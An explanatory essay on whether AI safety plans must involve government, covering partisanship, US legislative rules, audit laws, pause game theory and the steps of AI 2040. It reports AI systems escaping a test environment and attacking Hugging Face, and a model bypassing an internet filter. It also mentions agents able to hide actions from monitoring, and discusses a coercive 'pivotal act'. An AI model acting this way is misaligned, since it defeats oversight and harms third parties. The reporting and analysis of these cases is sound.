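# Keeping AI safety strategy non-partisan: whether and when a safety plan must take political action

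## What "political", "partisan" and "neutral" mean for a safety plan

An AI safety plan is a set of steps for preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, with someone named to carry out each step. Such plans differ on how severe the harm must be. The Illinois General Assembly's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder or theft if a human did it, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Many researchers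 fear that a model evading control could do harm on a far larger scale, up to human extinction.

Researchers, developers, campaigners and officials all write plans or the groundwork for them, and these documents differ widely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a long scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the US and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Developers publish "frontier AI frameworks", which explain how a company checks its models for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. Alfour (2026) reported in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the advocacy group ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*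 (2026) is a set of possible futures for policymakers to use in planning, and it carries a notice that it is not government policy.

A safety plan that goes beyond research soon involves asking a government for something, and people then want to know which side the planner is on. That question is hard to answer when "political" can mean several things.

### Four things "political" can mean

Some plans are political only in their effects. They change who holds power or money, or who gets heard, without any official having to take part. Around 2023, developers added "guardrails" (filters against bias, falsehood and hate speech) to their chatbots and image generators to protect their products. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from June 2024, reported that these filters could overcorrect and produce, for example, an all-Black portrait of the American founding fathers. People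 on the right, it said, took such results as proof that the big companies had built "woke" AI.

Other plans have at least one step that fails unless a legislature, an agency or a head of state acts. *AI 2040* is an extreme case, because the whole plan depends on a delay that requires the US and Chinese governments to act.

A plan can also become a subject of party conflict when politicians of one party attack it as the other party's project, even if the planners did nothing to invite this. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, the policy writer Leicht argued that safety policy had acquired a reputation as technology regulation from Joe Biden's presidency, although Democrats neither campaigned on it nor protested much when Donald Trump's administration turned away from it. In his view, it was associated with Democrats closely enough to draw retaliation, but too loosely for a Democratic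 victory to get it passed. He wrote before the November 2026 elections, in which AI helped decide many people's votes, so his claim about what a Democratic victory would achieve may be out of date. His account still clearly describes how an issue can be drawn into party conflict without either party adopting it.

Lastly, a plan can be partisan, which properly means tied to the success of one political party. Either the plan's success depends on that party winning, or its writers have shaped it to help that party win. For example, they might hold back a report on AI accidents until October to embarrass one senator. Election money raises suspicion of partisanship fastest, especially when it goes through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

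A non-partisan plan neither supports nor opposes any party, though it may firmly support or oppose particular policies. A plan is bipartisan if members of both main American parties support it (the usual term elsewhere is "cross-party"). A plan with supporters in only one party can still honestly be called non-partisan, though that is an uncomfortable position.

Outside audits of large AI developers are a useful test of these distinctions. Under the Illinois Act, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a certain size must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets the developer's unredacted safety documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit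 report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer could do all this voluntarily, but it could also pick a friendly auditor or stop after a bad year, and it takes a legislature to bind every large developer.

So the audit rule needs a government, but evidence that it serves a party is hard to find. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the Illinois House and 52 to 5 in the state Senate, and lists eleven Republicans among the sponsors. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that all five opponents were Republicans and that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers the law targets, supported it. In Congress, according to DLA Piper (2026), a bipartisan pair of legislators has circulated a draft under which the federal government would license the auditors itself. Legislators sometimes support a rule that happens to help their rivals, so votes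 alone don't settle whether the rule is partisan. But the auditor's task is the same whoever governs Illinois, and the rule gives neither party an advantage at the next election.

At the signing ceremony, Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar because many of them were "captive to special interests". A few speeches like that can make a neutral rule more of a partisan issue, even if its text stays the same.

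### Neutral between parties, not between values

A planner can be neutral between parties. A fair check is whether the planner would support the same text if the other party had drafted it, and would oppose a bad text from either party. But no concrete proposal is neutral between values, because anyone who sets its numbers has to decide how much delay, expense or loss of freedom safety is worth.

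The Illinois Act contains many such decisions. Lawmakers could have set the casualty threshold at 10 or at 5,000. The $500 million revenue test spares small companies the cost of an audit, but it also leaves a small company with a dangerous model unaudited. Companies may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and even the attorney general gets a redacted copy of the audit report. Someone who puts public scrutiny first would have written that clause differently. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, a major omission for anyone whose main worry is military AI. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors check whether a company has kept to its own standards. Developers therefore choose the standards they are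 audited against, within a list of topics the law requires them to cover.

None of these choices is Republican or Democratic in itself. The disagreement is often within the parties, or between legislators and industry. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, emphasized what differing state rules cost companies, especially small ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through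 2035, of which $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, but someone who rejects it could still think, for non-partisan reasons, that speed matters more than the audits.

What counts as "safety" depends on one's values. According to Axios in 2024, Elon Musk and his allies considered censorship a greater danger than hate speech. On that view, removing a model's guardrails makes it safer.

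A serious objection to separating the two kinds of neutrality is that parties are partly bundles of values, so a planner who chooses values partly chooses a party. The July 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, which holds that AI safety is politics, notes that "regulate tech companies" sounds left and "beat China" sounds right. That seems correct as far as it goes. A plan made up wholly of new duties on business will be closer to one party's usual positions than to the other's, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that reflects party loyalty. Still, a planner can in practice choose values without siding with one party, since the same plan may contain both audits, which sound left, and tighter controls on chip exports to China, which sound right.

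A planner cannot credibly claim that values play no part in the plan. Leicht argues that politicians listened to the "neutral expert" in 2023, when they knew how little they understood about AI and took the expert's recommendations along with the explanations. Now an aide can look up in a minute which side the expert took in the last big legislative fight.

### From laboratories to legislatures

For most of the 2010s, AI safety was a research subject. Axios dates the phrase "AI safety" to about 2014, among researchers who feared that an advanced AI would develop aims hostile to humanity. Those who wanted to change what companies built mostly talked to the companies. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 prompted governments to get involved. During 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly. Leicht credits those meetings with the founding of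 the UK's AI Safety Institute, which other countries copied, and the summit at Bletchley Park that November. That summit and the one in Seoul in May 2024 produced a series of commitments, including voluntary ones from developers. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023.

The fights began in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill on large models that split the technology industry and that the governor vetoed. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. California and New York nevertheless enacted safety laws for the largest developers late that year, and Illinois followed in July 2026. By the November 2026 congressional elections, the subject had reached ordinary voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI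 and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, voters angry about a data centre's electricity bill are not necessarily worried about a model that escapes control.

### The American rules

Two parties, the Democrats and the Republicans, hold nearly every seat in the US Congress. A bill must pass both the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100), and then get the president's signature. The House needs only a simple majority to pass a bill. In the Senate, 60 senators must agree to end debate on most bills before the final vote, which takes 51, as The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell* explains. Blocking a bill by denying it those 60 votes is called a filibuster. The threshold has been 60 since 1975, according to The Korea Times' *Bring back the full Senate filibuster to help America* (2026), but since 2013 it has not applied to most of the president's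 nominees. Certain budget bills are also exempt. Under the Constitution, treaties need two-thirds of the Senate.

Until President Trump leaves office in January 2029, a safety plan that includes a federal AI law needs either his signature or a good many Republican votes. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 260 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. They are four votes short of ending a Senate debate on their own. They could change that rule with 51 votes, which means they can lose only five of their own members, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) names four who oppose abolishing the filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 more votes in the Senate and about 30 more in the House.

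Republicans may not supply even the four votes. The New Republic's columnist thinks they almost never will, because a senator who helps Democrats reach 60 invites a well-funded challenger from the right. That may be true for health care and the minimum wage, but the record is more mixed on issues related to AI. Crowell & Moring note that on 9 November 2026 the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and the electricity costs of data centres. This is weak evidence about safety rules, because the vote was procedural and the bill was about energy.

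A president can act without Congress by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies. Orders can be issued quickly, but a successor can revoke them just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office. An order also can't do everything a law can. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from certain federal broadband money. The order did not repeal any state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, maintains that no president has the authority to do so.

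States may legislate on most matters that federal law leaves open, and a large state's rule can govern companies well beyond its borders. Lawmakers quoted in the Daily Herald estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market. But Congress can displace state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so opposition to preemption has at times been nearly unanimous.

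The proposal under consideration at the end of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline of a different version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. The choice between the two versions could decide how much further Illinois and other states can go on audits. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, objects to a preemption clause that would last three years, which he told the panel in December is "a lifetime in AI".

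## Can a safety plan do without political action?

Passing a federal AI law is slow and uncertain because of the filibuster, a possible veto and an unsettled fight over preemption. A planner might well therefore prefer a plan that doesn't involve government. Researchers would study the models, developers would promise to be careful, and customers would drop the careless ones.

### The case that it cannot

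*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* rejects that idea. It says the AI safety movement wants limits on computing power, export controls, legal liability for some of the richest companies on Earth, and treaties with rival powers. Only governments can do these things. A movement that stayed out of politics would have to give them all up, leaving only "people writing alignment papers nobody reads". (Alignment means making an AI system's aims match the ones its developers intended.) The essay's main advice is to keep quiet about unrelated causes, but it treats politics on AI itself as unavoidable.

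The argument is sound, but it shows only that anyone who wants those measures must deal with governments, not that the measures are necessary. Someone who expects the developers' own engineers to solve alignment in time could read the whole list and see no reason to seek government action, and the essay barely addresses that view.

The remark about papers is also unfair to technical work, which can improve safety without an act of Congress. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness that affected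 its production safeguards, though they had not verified the fixes.

One reader of the essay argued that avoiding politics had already done harm, because safety-minded people who were "allergic to the left" took jobs at the big developers and ended up helping them race. Another commenter replied that most employees there are fairly apolitical and like working on interesting technology. In either case, a safety researcher who joins a developer affects who holds power over AI, even without speaking to a legislator.

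The choice between the two routes may also be less stark than the essay suggests. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on the same forum, separates trying to stop the race to superintelligence through international coordination from trying to make the outcome good while the race goes on. Its author is pessimistic about the second plan but says the two are compatible. The author's impression is that the second gets far more money, so an extra dollar may do more good in the first, even for a donor who thinks that plan is unlikely to succeed. A commenter objected that the two do conflict, because people who have given up on stopping the race tend to want their own side to run faster.

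### What companies and markets can do without a law

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued for starting with voluntary commitments. He argued that regulators would have to write rules for risks that nobody understands well, that bad rules could obstruct progress, and that waiting for research to settle the matter could take decades. He favoured "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises that *if* a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, *then* certain safeguards will be in place before the company goes further. The first versions would be vague and poorly justified, and companies would revise them as they found faults, much as they do with early software releases. He still wanted governments to encourage this quick revision, rather than impose detailed rules or wait for the field to mature. Karnofsky now works at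 Anthropic, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

Companies need another reason to keep a promise that no law enforces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can provide one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. After a few recruits did this, he wrote, the other companies nearly always became much more interested in that practice. He reported sometimes seeing a similar effect with customers and the media.

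The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but argued that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about. His larger complaint was that a company has to stay near the front to set the example, and that staying there speeds up everyone else.

Insurance and industry standards could work in a similar way, and neither needs a new statute. An insurer that may have to pay for the damage a model does has a reason to inspect the developer and to charge a careless one more. A bank or hospital can refuse to buy from a supplier that ignores a safety standard. But the insurer's interest depends on courts that can make a developer pay, so a planner who relies on existing liability law still relies on government, though without having to campaign for anything.

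Liability is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and some of the harms that safety plans address would exceed any company's assets. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei said that liability is not enough by itself and asked for regulation as well. By June 2026 Anthropic had gone beyond asking companies to publish their safety practices. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called transparency alone "no longer sufficient", and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. If anyone gains from voluntary rules, these companies do, so their requests for binding ones are some evidence that binding rules are needed, though the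 companies also have an interest in helping to write them.

### Does seeking power backfire?

Another reason to keep away from government is that seeking power provokes opposition. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples were raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, withholding research and models, and recruiting students. Outsiders cannot check motives, so they judge a move by its effect on the balance of power and push back if they dislike that effect. He saw such pushback in criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He expected the pushback to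 get harder because, as AI becomes more important, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in.

Ngo's most practical advice is to make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates, rather than try to "ensure" a good outcome. A planner who feels responsible for ensuring one worries about everyone who might spoil it and tries to control them. They resist, so the planner worries more and seeks more control, and the resistance grows. Ngo would also have people spend more effort on informing the public and keeping power from concentrating.

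This argument against political action is weaker than it first appears, because most of the items on his list have nothing to do with governments. The critics he mentions were mainly angry about private conduct, such as a company's decision not to release a model or a rich donor's choice of what to fund. An unelected developer that sets the terms for a whole industry also exercises power. Ngo himself wrote that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power, and that avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself.

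A later reviewer on the forum gave the post a score of zero for a different reason. The reviewer believed that American voters are so firmly split into two camps that any issue prominent enough to produce laws will divide them, unless the electoral system changes. If so, Ngo's advice would be of little use, because safety advocates need prominence to pass laws, and prominence would make the issue divisive. That view may be too fatalistic, since Illinois passed its audit law with hardly any opposition in a year when AI was very prominent.

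### Two developers and a pause

Much of the case for government involvement rests on competition between developers, and a simple game makes that argument precise. Two developers each decide whether to pause training or continue. Higher numbers mean a better outcome for that developer.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 (rival gets 3) | 0 (rival gets 4) |
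| **Developer continues** | 4 (rival gets 0) | 1 (rival gets 1) |

If the rival pauses, the developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the developer gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better by one point in both cases, so the developer does not need to guess what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to pause together and get 3 each. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

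Now suppose that continuing carries a penalty of 2. If the rival pauses, continuing brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from pausing. If the rival continues, continuing brings 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 from pausing. Pausing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, as it would be with any penalty above 1.

The penalty does not have to come from a state. Customers could cancel contracts worth that much, insurers could raise their premiums, or the best researchers could leave. But the penalty must fall on both developers. If only the first developer has customers and staff who care about safety, it pauses while the second continues, and the careful company gets 0 while the other gets 4. Market pressure tends to be uneven in this way because the people who care most about safety choose the company that already takes it seriously. A law can apply to both companies, including the one that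 nobody else is pressing.

The game leaves out a great deal, including some factors that make voluntary action easier. For example, a developer that continues alone may lose control of its own model. If that danger lowers its payoff from 4 to 2, it does better to pause when its rival pauses, for a payoff of 3, though it should still continue if its rival continues. Each developer would then pause if it could be sure the other would too, so they need trustworthy information but no penalty.

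Developers also face this choice more than once. Suppose it recurs every few months, and each developer pauses until the other breaks ranks, then continues development in every later round. Steady pausing brings 3 a round. Breaking ranks brings 4 once and 1 a round from then on. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, steady pausing is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and breaking ranks is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Steady pausing is worth at least as much whenever *d* is one third or more, which is not a demanding condition. But this assumes that there will be later rounds. If a developer expects the winner of this round to dominate for good, the threat of lower payoffs later gives it no reason to pause.

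The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that builds several of these points into a more detailed model of a two-player race. The model has four variables: the gap in capability between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control (which may exceed the value of winning), and the uncertainty over whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these variables, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer the cases in which an agreement makes sense for both players.

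Even that model has only two players, while the real race has several American companies and several Chinese ones. Real pauses can also be partial. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The table also leaves out the people who would suffer from an accident, so two developers might both be content with an outcome that is terrible for everybody else.

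### What the developers did in 2026

In the simple game, a developer that pauses alone gets 0, and the year began much as the game predicts. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, which had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

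Both leading companies then paused some of their AI training. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found less severe incidents of its own, said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

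OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run because an automatic shutdown they expected did not happen.

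Under the simple game's payoffs, a developer should never pause alone, yet two did so without any AI law ordering them to. Most likely, the incidents changed the payoffs. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another escape would have further damaged its reputation and others' trust in it, so the company's own accident created a penalty for continuing. The pauses were also short, so a developer that paused alone gave up much less than assumed in the table. OpenAI decided for itself when its protections were good enough to resume.

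Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain away. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that he had also postponed the general release of some advanced models. He pointed out that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

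Anthropic's delay of its next Claude model in 2026 shows that competition does not make unilateral restraint impossible. Still, Anthropic was a favourable case. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had described it as the company winning the race, and a leader can survive a delay that a company in third place may not. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay. The day after the announcement, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, was still asking whether anyone else would slow down.

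The length of the pauses matters more than their number. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. *AI 2040* calls for ten. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year. Amodei's proposals show a similar gap between what a company does alone and what it wants the law to require. He wants an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build its successor, while Anthropic is trying out 14 days.

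### Which of Amodei's three steps can one company take?

Employees of AI companies had pressed for a slower pace before their employers did. They are one of the few groups that can hurt a developer without help from the state, because a company cannot easily replace its best researchers. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared at the end of July, according to the writer Jasmine Sun in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Six weeks later Amodei adopted the phrase and linked to the letter's site in an essay that set out a three-step plan.

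In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed first that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* lists the levels such an agreement could take, from a ban on clearly dangerous uses, through joint testing before release and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, to a general slowdown or pause. Amodei thought a general slowdown or pause unlikely in the near future, because one side might cheat and verification is difficult.

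A single company can take only the first of the three steps by itself. Anthropic committed to it at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that his company would follow. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) took this commitment seriously because it requires a company to spend money, give up confidentiality, and give outsiders the right to publish bad news. A company that did not mean it would have had little reason to offer it. The article treated the other two steps as demands on competitors that only a state could enforce.

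The practice has fallen short of the promise. thezvi reports that the developers have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a client. The Illinois law sets independence rules for auditors, but a developer that brings in evaluators voluntarily can set its own terms.

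Even so, embedded evaluators could do more than catch individual faults. If each developer would pause if it could trust the other to do the same, evaluators can show each one whether the other has paused. Outsiders have few other ways to find out. As The New Indian Express puts it, a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes.

The second step faces a legal obstacle that the game leaves out. Two developers may each decide to pause independently, but American competition law may treat an agreement between them to pause as a conspiracy to restrict output. Holland & Knight found that the existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection, and advised companies to involve the government. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust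 waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits. This obstacle may be the best single argument that a safety plan needs political action, because even a voluntary slowdown probably needs a government's permission if companies arrange it together.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that companies should work on common standards in parallel with legislation, because laws take time and AI advances quickly. But The American Conservative also quotes him as calling regulation the most effective way to pace AI development, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

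Critics attacked both the voluntary and the legislative halves of the plan. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) described it as a familiar way to raise rivals' costs, arguing that a company gains nothing by restricting itself until the state restricts everyone else too. The American Conservative warned that only rich, established companies could carry the burden. Karpf raised nearly the opposite objection, asking why anyone should let the industry police itself or trust Amodei to set its pace. Ngo's prediction about resistance held up well here. But the voluntary half met suspicion as readily as the legislative half, so Amodei would not have avoided the dispute by leaving the state out of his plan.

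Governments were not eager for a slowdown either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony. On 29 September, less than three weeks after the essay, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

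The accord doesn't clearly support either side. It took a president to bring the six companies together, so it was a political act, but it created no legal duty. In terms of the game, it may help each developer believe that the others will be careful, but the only penalty it adds for a careless developer is embarrassment. It also leaves competition law as it was, since a president cannot change a statute by signing an accord with companies.

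A safety plan can therefore do without political action if it needs one developer to improve its security, let evaluators in or wait six weeks. A plan that needs every leading developer to slow down for a year, including those that would rather not, requires political action unless customers, insurers and staff demand far more of all of them than they did in 2026.

### One decisive act

Some people in AI safety have hoped to avoid the need for political action through a "pivotal act", in which a small group builds a powerful, well-controlled AI before anyone else does and uses it once to prevent all others from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, used the example of an AI that destroys every advanced AI chip in the world. He offered it to show how much power such an act would take, not as his actual proposal. The idea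 is attractive because a group that could do this wouldn't need a treaty or votes.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in a 2022 essay on "pivotal act" intentions that such a plan is itself an exercise of power over others. The group would be preparing to disable other people's property by force and without their consent. Anyone who found out would have good reason to treat the group as a threat, and its own staff would have to work towards an attack on the rest of the world. Critch preferred that developers help outside institutions, including governments, impose limits that people could accept as legitimate. Ngo's warning about "ensuring" outcomes applies especially to pivotal acts, which are attempts to make everyone else's cooperation unnecessary.

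The game shows how the plan could make the race worse even if nobody carried it out. Suppose a developer believes its rival will use a lead to shut it down for good. Its payoff from pausing alone then falls from 0 to something much worse, say −5. The penalty for continuing now has to exceed 6, instead of 1, to make pausing the better reply to a rival that continues, so any agreement is harder to reach.

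Defenders can argue that preventing extinction matters more than obtaining consent, which would carry weight if the group could be confident that its AI was under control, that the act would work the first time and that no better option remained. A group racing hostile rivals in secret is badly placed to be confident of any of this. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* mentions a milder variant, in which a developer races ahead to build systems with frightening abilities, uses them to rally world leaders, and then uses its lead to work on safety. This avoids most of Critch's objection, because the developer persuades others rather than coercing them. But it works only if those leaders then act, so the political step still has to happen, later and with less time.

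## Finding the steps that need a government, and choosing when to act

Most safety plans mix steps that a company could take next week with steps that need an act of Congress or a treaty. A planner has to look at each step separately to find out how much politics a plan involves.

### Four questions for each step

The work starts with a list in which every step consists of one action and someone to carry it out. "The industry shares its safety research" is not yet a step, because it doesn't oblige any particular company to do anything. The planner then asks four questions about each step:

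1. Who must act?
2. Can they act alone, with the money, information and legal authority they already have?
3. Would they keep to it if a rival did not?
4. Can only a state compel the step, or verify that it has happened?

The answers put each step into one of four groups. A step needs only one organisation if that organisation can take it alone and would keep to it whatever its rivals did. An agreement among firms is enough if each developer would take the step provided the others did, and they could check on one another without government help, though competition law may prevent such an agreement. The step needs domestic law, which here includes budgets and executive orders, if an important developer would refuse or cheat, or if only an official with legal powers could inspect. It needs an agreement between states if the rival is in a country where that law has no force.

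A planner should answer for the least willing actor, since one developer that keeps racing can undo the restraint of four others. The planner should also choose the least political group in which the step would still work. For example, government money would speed up a lot of safety research, but research that private donors can pay for doesn't need a government.

### The steps in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026, and its detail makes it a good plan to practise on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, outlined it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the story, little changes at first. AI disrupts some professions in 2027 and 2028, AI companies grow richer, and by the 2028 election AI is the topic Americans talk about most. The next president can let the companies race (Plan D), slow them slightly without giving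 up the lead over China (Plan C), do the same while sabotaging Chinese projects (Plan B), shut AI development down (Plan S) or make a deal with China (Plan A), which *AI 2040* recommends.

Under Plan A, the US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team thinks 98.5% of them could be found. The chips go into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors may inspect. AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the monitoring system is set up. Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems work on alignment for years before anyone builds superintelligence. Throughout, developers publish how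 they train their models.

The deal might still collapse, and by then both countries would have far more chips to race with. So each side must be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. The paper suggests using chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. It also suggests building in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that an attack on them is less likely to start a world war. For 2027, before any deal, it lists smaller domestic measures.

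Eight of the steps sort as follows.

| Step | Who must act | Would they keep to it if a rival did not? | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build prototype devices for monitoring data centres | Engineers and their funders | Yes | One organisation alone |
| Publish the values a developer wants its model to follow | Each developer | Probably | One organisation alone |
| Use at most 20% of computing power for research and training | Each developer | No | Agreement among firms for a trial, domestic law to last |
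| Protect employees who report dangers | Congress or a state legislature | Yes | Domestic law |
| Publish all frontier research activity | Each developer | No | Domestic law, then an agreement between states |
| Locate existing AI chips and declare them to the rival | Both governments | They would locate them, but not declare them | Domestic law, then an agreement between states |
| Keep AI below a common capability ceiling | Both governments | No | Agreement between states |
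| Let the rival destroy new data centres | Both governments and the host countries | No | Agreement between states |

Much of the work on monitoring devices can happen without a vote. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. He would like governments to offer grants, or just to announce that they may require such devices one day, but companies and donors could begin without either. Alexander says he has already recommended grants to organisations working on the technology.

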